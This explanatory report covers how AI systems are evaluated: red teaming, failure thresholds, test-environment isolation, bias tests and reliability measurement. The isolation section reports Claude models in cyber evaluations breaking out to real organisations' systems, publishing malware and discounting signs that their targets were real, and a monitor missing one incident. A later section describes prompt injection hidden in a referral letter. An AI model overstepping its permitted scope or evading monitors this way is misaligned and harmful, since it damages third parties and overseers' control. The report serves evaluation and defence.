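When real cases are too scarce, or trying them would put people at risk, evaluators can generate them. Singapore AISI advises starting from good real examples, creating variations, and having experts compare the results with real user logs and known edge cases. (Systematic variation of inputs is also a test of robustness, the subject of a later section.)

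Testing driving software on a list of predefined scenarios gives no crash rate unless someone knows how often each scenario occurs. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that instead fills the roads with traffic modelled on natural driving, so that dangerous situations arise during a journey. The researchers ran about 6,000 episodes with the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver.

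That number calls for some caution because the researchers gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, which ruled out errors by cameras and other sensors. The human rate is also close to the rate of *reported* crashes on real roads that Kalra and Paddock used, so the comparison seems to be between simulated crashes and reported real ones. A simulated failure is a good reason to investigate, but a simulated failure rate is only as reliable as the simulation's match to the real world, which someone has to check against real data.

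### Red teaming

A red team may consist of people, other AI models or both. A model can make thousands of attempts overnight, though they may be much alike. A doctor makes fewer attempts but may think of a patient no engineer would imagine.

Companies' own teams are unlikely to think of everything. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on general-purpose AI, Longpre (2025) estimated that about a billion people used such systems, in so many languages that internal testers probably could not speak them all. He sees outside testers as a complement to in-house ones because they bring other expertise and more independence, though they have less access and many can try a system only after release. At the time, people who found flaws in AI systems mostly lacked the legal protection and rewards that exist for ordinary security flaws, and some did not report flaws because they were unsure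 where to send them. A lack of published failures is therefore weak evidence that a product has none.

A single red-team finding proves that a failure is possible but does not show how common it is. If 12 of 400 attempts succeed, the 3% is the testers' success rate with inputs they chose to cause failures. Ordinary users might hit the same problem every day or once in ten years. The rule of three also does not apply when a team finds nothing in 400 attempts, because the attempts were not random draws from real use. The team may have been inexperienced or had only an afternoon. A useful report gives the testers' expertise, time and access, and the version they tested.

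To estimate how often a failure found in testing will happen in use, the evaluator has to describe the circumstances that triggered it, check records for how often those circumstances arise, and run the system in them many times. This is often possible when the trigger is an unusual kind of scan, but it is much harder for deliberate misuse, because people who learn of a weakness may start to exploit it.

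### From severity and frequency to a threshold

A release decision has to combine how bad a failure would be with how often it would happen. For the hospital, the expected number of harmful misses in a year is

scans per year × share with the condition × chance of a miss × chance that no safeguard catches it

Suppose a hospital does 100,000 scans a year, one in 2,000 shows the condition, and the system misses 5% of those cases. If staff fail to catch one in five of these misses, which is a guess, then 0.5 patients a year are missed, or one every two years. At the top of the confidence interval for the system's miss rate, the figure is 0.8 a year. The hospital can then compare this with what happens without the system.

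Alternatively, it can set a maximum rate for each type of failure based on how harmful that failure would be, then use the rule of three to calculate how many tests without a failure would be needed to support that limit. The rates below are illustrative.

| Failure | Likely harm | Highest acceptable rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A few minutes of a radiologist's time | 1 in 20 non-urgent scans | 60 |
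| Missed rib fracture | Delayed pain relief | 1 in 100 such scans | 300 |
| Missed tension pneumothorax | Death | 1 in 1,000 such scans | 3,000 |

The most serious failure is the hardest to test for because it requires the most evidence and the relevant cases are the rarest. Finding three thousand cases of tension pneumothorax would take about six million random scans. When the hospital can't collect enough cases to show that the system meets a threshold, it can rely less on the system, for example by having a radiologist read every scan promptly whether or not there is an alert.

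A human backup, such as a radiologist who reads the same scans as the AI system, is often the strongest part of a safety argument, but it is easy to overrate. If the system and the radiologist each miss 1% of cases, together they miss one in 10,000 only if their errors are unrelated. If both struggle with the same faint scans, the combined miss rate could be close to 1%.

Singapore AISI recommends treating some failures as unacceptable at any rate, but such a rule also needs to specify a sample size. A system that misses no tension pneumothorax in ten test cases could still have a miss rate of about 26%. If the vendor fixes a failure and the system then passes the same cases, this shows only that the fix worked on those cases. Setting a new bound on the failure rate requires new cases.

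### Making the test environment safe

Tests of dangerous behaviour can cause damage, particularly when the system can take actions. Singapore AISI therefore wants test environments, even realistic ones, to be isolated enough that tests cannot affect live systems. In 2026 it became clear that this isolation can easily fail.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models were asked to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open without either company knowing. In one incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another,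 a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic found the incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, which it searched after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 64% chance of seeing none of the six. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact, and had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

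On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had discounted evidence that their targets were real.

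Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that Claude Mythos 5 could take severely harmful actions. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and this sort of gap cannot be found by looking at the list of test scenarios alone. When Anthropic built such an exercise afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in roughly 30%. These rates do not measure how often such situations arise in real use, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results carry over.

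The August post sets out checks for organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards:

- Isolate the environment from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Try to find weaknesses in the isolation, under close human supervision, before the main test.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot finish a task may look for a way outside it.
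- State the permitted targets and actions as instructions, and not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

The monitor needs testing too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

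A hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it tests an assistant that can message patients or order drugs. It should use invented patient records, confirm that no message or order can leave the test system, and have someone monitor the test who can stop it.

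## How is bias tested, and what can a bias test prove?

A bias test compares a system's results for different groups of people, such as men and women or older and younger patients. It can show that a gap of a certain size existed, by a certain measure, among the people tested. It is much weaker as evidence that a system is fair, partly because a system that does well on one measure of fairness often does badly on another.

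### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

The simplest measure compares how often the system selects people from each group:

selection-rate ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. Calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing who deserved selection, so an employer can do it the day after screening applicants.

Equal error rates are a stricter standard. Sensitivity must be the same in every group, and so must specificity:

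P(flagged | true case, group A) = P(flagged | true case, group B)

P(not flagged | other case, group A) = P(not flagged | other case, group B)

Calibration within groups concerns systems that give each case a probability. Among patients to whom the system gives a 70% chance of an urgent condition, about 70% should have one, whether they are old or young:

P(true case | score s, group) = s, for every group and every score

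Suppose the hospital's scan reader has equal error rates for older and younger patients, but urgent conditions are twice as common among the older ones.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly urgent | 200 | 100 |
| Urgent scans flagged | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Other scans flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All scans flagged | 240 (24%) | 170 (17%) |
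| Alerts that were correct | 160 of 240 (67%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |

The selection-rate ratio is 17 ÷ 24, or 0.71. Calibration fails too, because an alert means a 67% chance of an emergency for an older patient and a 47% chance for a younger one, so no single probability printed on the alert can be right for both. The hospital could make the alerts equally trustworthy by cutting the younger patients' false alarms from 90 to 40, but their false-alarm rate would then be 4.4%, compared with 10% for older patients. It could equalise the alert rates by flagging 70 more younger patients, but at least 50 of those alerts would be false.

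Better engineering can shrink these conflicts but not remove them. If a system is calibrated, its average score in a group equals the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of the group's true cases and y the average score of its other cases. Then

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to y ÷ (1 − x) = p ÷ (1 − p)

A yes-or-no system with equal error rates has the same x and the same y in both groups, so the left side is the same for both, but the right side is the same only if the base rates are equal. The exception is a perfect system, where x is 1 and y is 0, so the division is undefined. Even a perfect scan reader would fail a test of equal selection rates, because it would flag 20% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones.

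The choice therefore depends on what the system is for. In emergency triage, the worst error is a missed emergency, so it makes sense to compare sensitivity first and accept unequal alert rates. A doctor who reads a risk score as a probability needs that score to be calibrated. In hiring, employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done, so the selection rate is the only one of these measures they can calculate for every applicant.

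### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for selection rates comes from US employment guidelines, which the federal agency for job discrimination adopted with other agencies (EEOC, 1978). A group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if a screening tool passes 30% of men, the threshold for women is 24%.

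A gap smaller than the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, while a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. An employer can defend a tool that has adverse impact by showing that it validly predicts job performance. When two tools are about equally valid, the guidelines favour the one with less adverse impact, so there is good reason to ask competing vendors for the same figures.

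A ratio can also hide a gap when nearly everyone passes. If a background check clears 98% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.96, close to parity, but the second group is rejected three times as often.

The rule's future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that by July the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, effective January 2027. *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, on the website TrustList, reports that the commission voted 2–1 for the rescission on December 8. That vote needs confirmation, because NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers'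 race* (2026) covers the same day's meeting but does not mention it.

Employers would still have reason to test. Title VII itself imposes liability for disparate impact, and National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce it whatever happens to the guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the Justice Department's opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring selection tools. New York City's bias-audit law, covered in a later section, also uses selection-rate ratios.

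### How many people a bias test needs

Suppose a screening tool selects 15 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The 95% interval for the difference between two rates is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here the gap between the selection rates for men and women is 10 ± 17 percentage points, or from about −7 to +27, so the tool might strongly favour men or slightly favour women. Even if it selected 25% of each, about half of all tests this small would produce a ratio below 0.8. A pass is also weak evidence, because if the true rates were 30% and 20%, about one test in four would miss the problem.

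For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| True selection rates | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 290 |
| 30% and 24% | 0.80 | 860 |
| 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 3,550 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | 6,740 |

Tests of error rates need even more scans, because only the urgent ones count towards sensitivity. To detect a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the hospital needs about 200 urgent scans from each group. If 5% of scans are urgent, it needs about 4,000 scans per group in total.

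Adding people to the larger group reduces the margin of error very little. With 5,000 men and 50 women, the margin in the hiring example is still 11 points. A vendor's report should therefore give the size of the smallest group, since the total can be large even when one group is tiny.

### Overlapping groups and missing data

A tool can select people at equal rates by race and by sex and still disadvantage people of a particular race and sex. For example, if 100 people apply from each of four groups and the tool selects 25 Black men, 15 Black women, 15 white men and 25 white women, its selection rate is 20% for Black applicants, for white applicants, for men and for women. The ratios of selection rates by race and by sex are both 1.00, but Black women's selection rate is only 0.6 times that of Black men or white women.

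Testing intersections of groups quickly leaves little data for each one. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants leave an average of 25 in each. If an evaluator tests 40 comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, about two will look significant by chance. It is best to choose the most important intersections before seeing the results, and to check any surprising gap on new data.

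Many buyers do not know their applicants' or patients' race. They can ask, but the people who answer may differ from those who decline. They can also estimate race from names and addresses, but mistakes in the estimates usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 30% and 20% in two groups of equal size, and the estimates put a random fifth of each group in the other. The measured rates will be 28% and 22%, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher will appear to be 0.79 instead of 0.67.

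Under the 1978 guidelines, if an employer has no data on a tool's impact and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, federal agencies may infer adverse impact. NPR reports that the EEOC voted on December 8, 2026 to end the yearly reports in which large companies broke down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex. Those reports covered employees and not applicants, so they could not replace an employer's own screening records. The EEOC also plans to propose ending the guidelines' requirement to keep such records.

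### Labels that carry past bias

Error rates and calibration are both measured against the answers recorded as correct in the data. If managers have rated women below what their work deserved, a hiring tool that reproduces those ratings can have identical error rates for men and women, because the biased ratings are the answers it is tested against.

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested three established models on 10.6 million hospital discharges from Maryland and Florida. The models predict which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, so that staff can give those patients extra help. In Florida, one model, used with its published settings, missed 47% of the White patients who returned and 28% of the Black patients who did. It also wrongly flagged 34% of the White patients who did not return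 and 47% of the Black patients who did not.

Wang and colleagues think it could be badly wrong to conclude from these results that White patients were missing out on help while hospitals wasted effort on Black patients. Black patients had more chronic illness and longer stays on average, and some who needed to return to hospital may have delayed or gone without care. They would be recorded as patients who did not return, and the model's correct warnings would be counted as false alarms. A hospital that responded by moving resources away from Black patients would be taking help from the sicker group.

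This explanation is plausible, but discharge records cannot confirm it because they only include visits that took place. Evaluators need other evidence of whether patients required care, such as test results or a clinician's review of a sample of the false alarms.

### Changing only the name or the dialect

With language models, evaluators can test for bias without knowing the right answer. They give the model the same résumé twice, changing only the applicant's name to suggest a different race or sex, and see whether the model's decision changes.

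Each résumé serves as its own comparison, so these tests can detect small effects. Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés under two names and changes its decision on 30 of them, favouring the first name 22 times and the second 8. The gap is 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.5. With two separate groups of 1,000 applicants and selection rates around 30%, the margin of error would be about 4 points, too large to detect that gap. The evaluator should also rerun some résumés unchanged to see how many decisions change anyway.

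In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills. They gave Black men lower scores, a penalty that a test by sex alone would have missed. At a given cut-off, the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

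The wording around the résumé can matter as much as the name. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, even with the simple anti-bias instructions that earlier work had suggested could remove bias. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The penalty for Black men in the other study and the preference for Black candidates in this one suggest that a vendor's name test is weak evidence about a buyer's system if the buyer uses a different model or prompt.

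Dialect tests work similarly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models matched texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the speakers. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, even though no text mentioned race. These tests are harder to build than name tests, because someone who knows both dialects has to check that the two versions mean the same thing.

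A swap test measures whether the model reacts to the name or dialect itself. A model that ignores names could still reject more women by marking down career breaks, and only comparing selection rates among real applicants would reveal that.

### The objections to NIST's draft

Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), criticised AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests. NFHA had tried the draft out on its own bias test, which looked for racial steering in the homes that several language models recommended to prospective buyers. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), dated March 31, the signatories argue that the most consequential decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure, and that without explicit civil-rights guidance at that stage, a well-run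 evaluation can miss the most important harms.

They want evaluators in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for disparate impact and for disparate treatment, where changing only a person's group changes the output. They also want results for each protected group and a record of whether the chosen benchmark can detect such disparities. They warn that a model can score well on existing benchmarks because the benchmarks leave out many forms of discrimination.

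In the housing trial, people who audited the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The alliance also warned that a supplier could retire the model acting as judge, which would break the whole test. The letter gives no figures for how much steering the models showed, so it is better evidence about how to run such a test than about the models.

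NIST does not appear to have replied. When it opened the draft for comment, it said it did not plan to publish the feedback. It also acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. That partly addresses the signatories' request for human review and field testing. But the guidance is voluntary, so even a final version that adopted all their wording could not require anyone to run a bias test.

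### Why a vendor's pooled result may not hold for one buyer

Vendors often combine several customers' data to get large enough groups, but this can create a worse problem than small samples. In the example below, a vendor pools data from two employers that use the same tool.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 238 of 680 (35%) | 0.70 |
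| Employer 2 | 60 of 600 (10%) | 22 of 320 (7%) | 0.69 |
| Pooled | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule at both employers, yet the pooled result is perfect. A larger share of group B applied to the employer with the higher selection rate, which hides the gap. A vendor can avoid this by reporting each customer's ratio separately.

The same tool can also pass a bias test at one employer and fail at another because they use different cut-off scores. Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with group B's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. An employer that interviews the top half of group A will interview 42% of group B, for a ratio of 0.84, which passes. One that interviews only the top tenth of group A will interview about 7% of group B, for a ratio of 0.69, which fails.

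In the readmission data, Wang and colleagues found that racial gaps in error rates varied between hospitals, even within a state. The gaps generally shrank as the share of Black patients rose, and for two of the models the bias reversed in Florida hospitals where most patients were Black. Smaller gaps did not necessarily mean better care. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, readmission rates were above average for both Black and White patients.

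Retraining one of the models on data from each state reduced the racial gap in false alarms from 11 points to 4 in Maryland and from 13 to 8 in Florida. A buyer that finds a gap may therefore be able to ask the vendor to adjust the system instead of rejecting it, but the adjusted version will need its own test.

When a buyer has too few people for a reliable local test, the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from employers elsewhere that used the tool "in the same manner in similar circumstances". This standard is sensible outside hiring too. A small clinic could rely on results from a hospital with similar patients and the same alert threshold until it has collected enough of its own cases to check those results.

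## How is robustness to changed conditions tested?

A robustness test compares a system's results before and after a change in conditions. There are four main kinds of change, and each needs its own test.

| What changes | Hospital example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Small details of the input | A doctor misspells a drug name or rewords a question | Run the same cases with and without the alteration |
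| Someone tries to mislead the system | A referral letter hides instructions to an AI assistant | Plant attacks in ordinary tasks and count how many succeed |
| The people or the place | A second hospital has older patients and different scanners | Measure the system on that hospital's cases |
| The time or the software version | The vendor updates the model | Rerun a fixed set of cases after each update, and score recent cases regularly |

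The results of many systems also vary from run to run when nothing has changed, so evaluators have to measure that variation first.

### Repeating the same task

Suppose an assistant that books follow-up appointments has a 90% chance of success on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that k runs all succeed is then 0.9^k. For eight runs that is 43%, so a clinic with eight bookings a day would have at least one failure on most days.

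A 90% average can also come from an assistant that always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 10. That assistant will succeed eight times out of eight on 90% of the tasks, and staff could learn to do the other ten themselves.

To tell these cases apart, evaluators run each task n times, count the successes, c, and work out how often k runs picked from the n would all be successes:

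all-runs success = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a task succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successful runs, so the task scores 54% for k = 2. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking work, uses this formula but warns that the result gives the probability that k new attempts will all succeed only if the attempts are independent and the configuration stays the same.

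Researchers write this measure as pass^k. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises as k grows. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 52% of attempts. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times.

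Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, ran a similar test with 45 financial audit tasks and eight runs of each.

| Test | Model | Average success | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit tasks, 8 runs (Huang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 48% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% |
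| | Kimi K3 | 57% | 18% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 look equally good on average, but Astra had far more tasks that it completed on every attempt, because its failures were mostly on the same tasks while Kimi K3's were spread across different ones. The audit figures are less precise because there were only 45 tasks, and the 95% interval for Opus 5.5's 44% runs from about 31% to 59%. The audit test was also strict, since a run failed if it missed any one of about ten criteria. Opus 5.5 met 96% of the criteria on average.

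Models that fail a task inconsistently are often able to do the steps they missed. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each task. For 10 of the models, more than half of the steps they left out in a failed run were ones they carried out in another run of the same task.

### Rewording, noise and faults

In a perturbation test, the evaluator alters cases in ways that should not change the right answer, such as adding typing errors to a question or slightly blurring a scan. A common measure is

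robustness = accuracy on the altered cases ÷ accuracy on the original cases

This ratio can hide changes in individual answers. If rewording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, the ratio is still 1. Counting the answers that change, and comparing that number with a rerun that uses the original wording, is more informative. If 24 of 200 answers change after rewording but 20 change when the evaluator asks the same questions again, the rewording itself may have had little effect.

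As in the dialect tests, someone also has to check that the alteration preserves the meaning. Changing "chest pain for two days" to "recent chest pain" removes a fact a doctor might need, so a system may be right to answer differently.

Results on altered cases should be reported separately from results on ordinary ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, advises evaluators not to average the two. A system that scores 94% on 900 ordinary cases and 40% on 100 altered ones averages 89%, and that figure alone doesn't show how much worse the system does on altered cases. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which tests agents on questions about health records, reports separate results for 1,008 questions under clean conditions and 1,008 under noisy ones.

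### The Princeton measurements of AI agents

The most detailed work on these questions is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton. It tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks with verified answers, taken from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

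The group ran every task five times. It also tried five rewordings of each task, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed formats, for example by writing dates differently. Finally, it asked the agents how confident they were in their work. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts, each from 0 to 1:

- consistency, which is how little the outcome, the actions and the cost vary between runs;
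- robustness, which is the ratio above, capped at 1, for rewordings, faults and format changes;
- predictability, which is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success.

A task with success rate p gets an outcome score of (2p − 1)², which is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

In its March 2026 comment on NIST's draft, Princeton University reported on an earlier round of tests with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability had improved only slightly. The university urged NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to warn evaluators against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability.

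The early round's formula mistakenly gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored no better than an even split. The corrected formula gives four out of five a score of 0.36. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the main finding still held after the correction and the addition of newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA they were no more reliable.

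Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, but rewording caused more trouble. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that even the most reliable agent overall kept only 77% of its accuracy when the tasks were reworded. Reliability also varied with the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. An agent that always fails counts as consistent, so weak agents start with high scores. On GAIA, the least accurate agent solved 13% of the tasks and the most accurate 79%, yet both scored 0.84 for consistency of outcome. Across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent had a reliability of 0.69 and the most accurate 0.85, which halves the distance to a perfect score. The error rate fell further, from 83% to 20%. Reliability did lag, then,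 though perhaps less dramatically than the group's charts suggest.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan summarize the early results and acknowledge that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if progress continued in a straight line. They don't believe it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

Some evidence also suggests that better models are more repeatable. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents diagnosed each software failure three times. With a model called Luna, they got 32–36% of cases right in some runs and wrong in others. With the stronger Sol, that share was only 7–8%, while the share of cases solved at least once rose by just 2 to 7 points. Three runs of the same agent on Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%, a spread wide enough to reverse a comparison between two products. The Princeton tracker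 had not added any late-2026 models by the end of November, so it can't show whether its trend still holds.

For a buyer, the separate measures are more useful than the overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping them separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. The minimum should depend on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works without review.

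### Inputs designed to mislead

Random alterations test how a system handles ordinary variation, but an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. The Princeton group did not test attacks, so a high robustness score in its tests is no evidence of security.

A major concern for agents is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the system will read. For example, a referral letter might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the hospital's assistant to email out the patient's record. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent tests, lists the three measures used in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. All three matter because an agent that refused to open any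 letter would block every attack but could not do its job.

Even a low success rate for attacks can be too high. If 5% of malicious letters work and an attacker sends 50, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. Developers can train a system to resist a published list of attacks, so evaluators need a red team to devise new ones.

### Moving to another hospital

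When a system moves to a new place, the data it receives may differ from the data its makers used, which is called a distribution shift. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, measured the effect using 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. For each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they built a model that used 14 facts from a patient's first day, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They then ran each model at the other hospitals, using 1,631 stays from each so that no model had more data than another.

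They also grouped the hospitals into four regions, built a model for each region from 5,000 stays, and tested each model in the other regions. The table gives the median result, with the range of the middle half of results in brackets.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC in the new place | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.83) | 0.80 (0.80 to 0.81) |
| Change in AUROC from home | −0.018 (−0.065 to +0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to +0.016) |
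| Calibration slope (1 is ideal) | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.02) |
| Gap in missed deaths between racial groups | 9 points (5 to 17) | 4 points (2 to 7) |

AUROC typically fell only slightly when models were tested at other hospitals, and some models did better there than at the hospital where they were developed. But the model developed at the hospital with the most stays, where the death rate was unusually low, lost a median of 0.087. A vendor that develops its product at one large, atypical hospital could see a similar drop.

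Calibration worsened more. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.85 and no other error, a predicted risk of 2% would correspond to an actual risk of about 3.5%, and a predicted risk of 90% to about 87%. The racial gaps ran in both directions, and a model's AUROC did not reveal them. They were smaller between regions but did not disappear. The regional models had three times as much training data, so pooling hospitals may not fully explain the improvement.

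A buyer probably cannot skip the test and just compare its patients with the vendor's. Patient data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals, but the size of the difference was only weakly related to the loss of performance. The study used simple models and old data from a single telehealth programme, so the exact losses may not apply to current products. It provides stronger evidence that results vary between hospitals in ways that are hard to predict.

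### Later dates and new versions

Singh and colleagues did not test the effect of changes over time. A hospital with two years of stored scans can test this by running the system on each quarter's scans separately. It needs about 200 urgent scans in each quarter to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the same number it would need in each group to compare two groups of patients. A steady result shows only that the changes during those two years did not noticeably reduce the system's sensitivity, so the hospital has to repeat the test as new cases arrive.

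Software updates are more abrupt. A test result applies to the combination of parts the evaluator tested, and changing any part can invalidate the result.

| Update | What may change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any answer, including ones the vendor did not mean to affect | Everything |
| Prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) | Any answer | Everything |
| Retrieved documents | Answers on that subject, and others if a new document displaces an old one in searches | Questions on the subject, plus a sample of the rest |
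| Tools | What the system can do, and how it reads the results | Every task that may use the tool, including the safety tests |

A regression test detects such changes by running the old and new versions on the same fixed set of cases. The evaluator should read every case whose result changed, because the total score can rise even when the new version makes new errors. If a system goes from 188 right out of 200 to 190, it may have fixed ten cases and broken eight, and the eight could include a missed tension pneumothorax. If six cases break and none improve, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time.

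When results vary between runs, one new failure after an update is weak evidence that the update caused it. A system that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 57% chance of failing at least once in eight runs, even if the update changed nothing. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one helps, while the vendor still offers it. The scoring must also stay the same, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises. If a model does the scoring and its supplier replaces it, the evaluator can have the new model grade stored answers from both versions of the tested system.

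When Ruby on Rails (2026), a web software project, tested models on coding tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 90% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 92%. Their results differed much more on one task, which was worded like a security report. Fable 5 failed it in all three attempts, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. An update could also make a model fail a task that the previous version passed.

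Buyers should not count on updates to fix consistent failures, though. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that tasks a model always failed remained failures after an upgrade 93% to 99% of the time. Toloka sells AI data and evaluation services, so this figure needs independent confirmation.

### Variations that nobody listed

A system that passes tests with typing errors, blurred scans and renamed data fields has shown only that it can handle those alterations. The rule of three does not apply here, just as it does not apply to red-team attempts, because testers did not draw the alterations at random from real use. The same alterations may also cause problems in combination, and most tests try one at a time.

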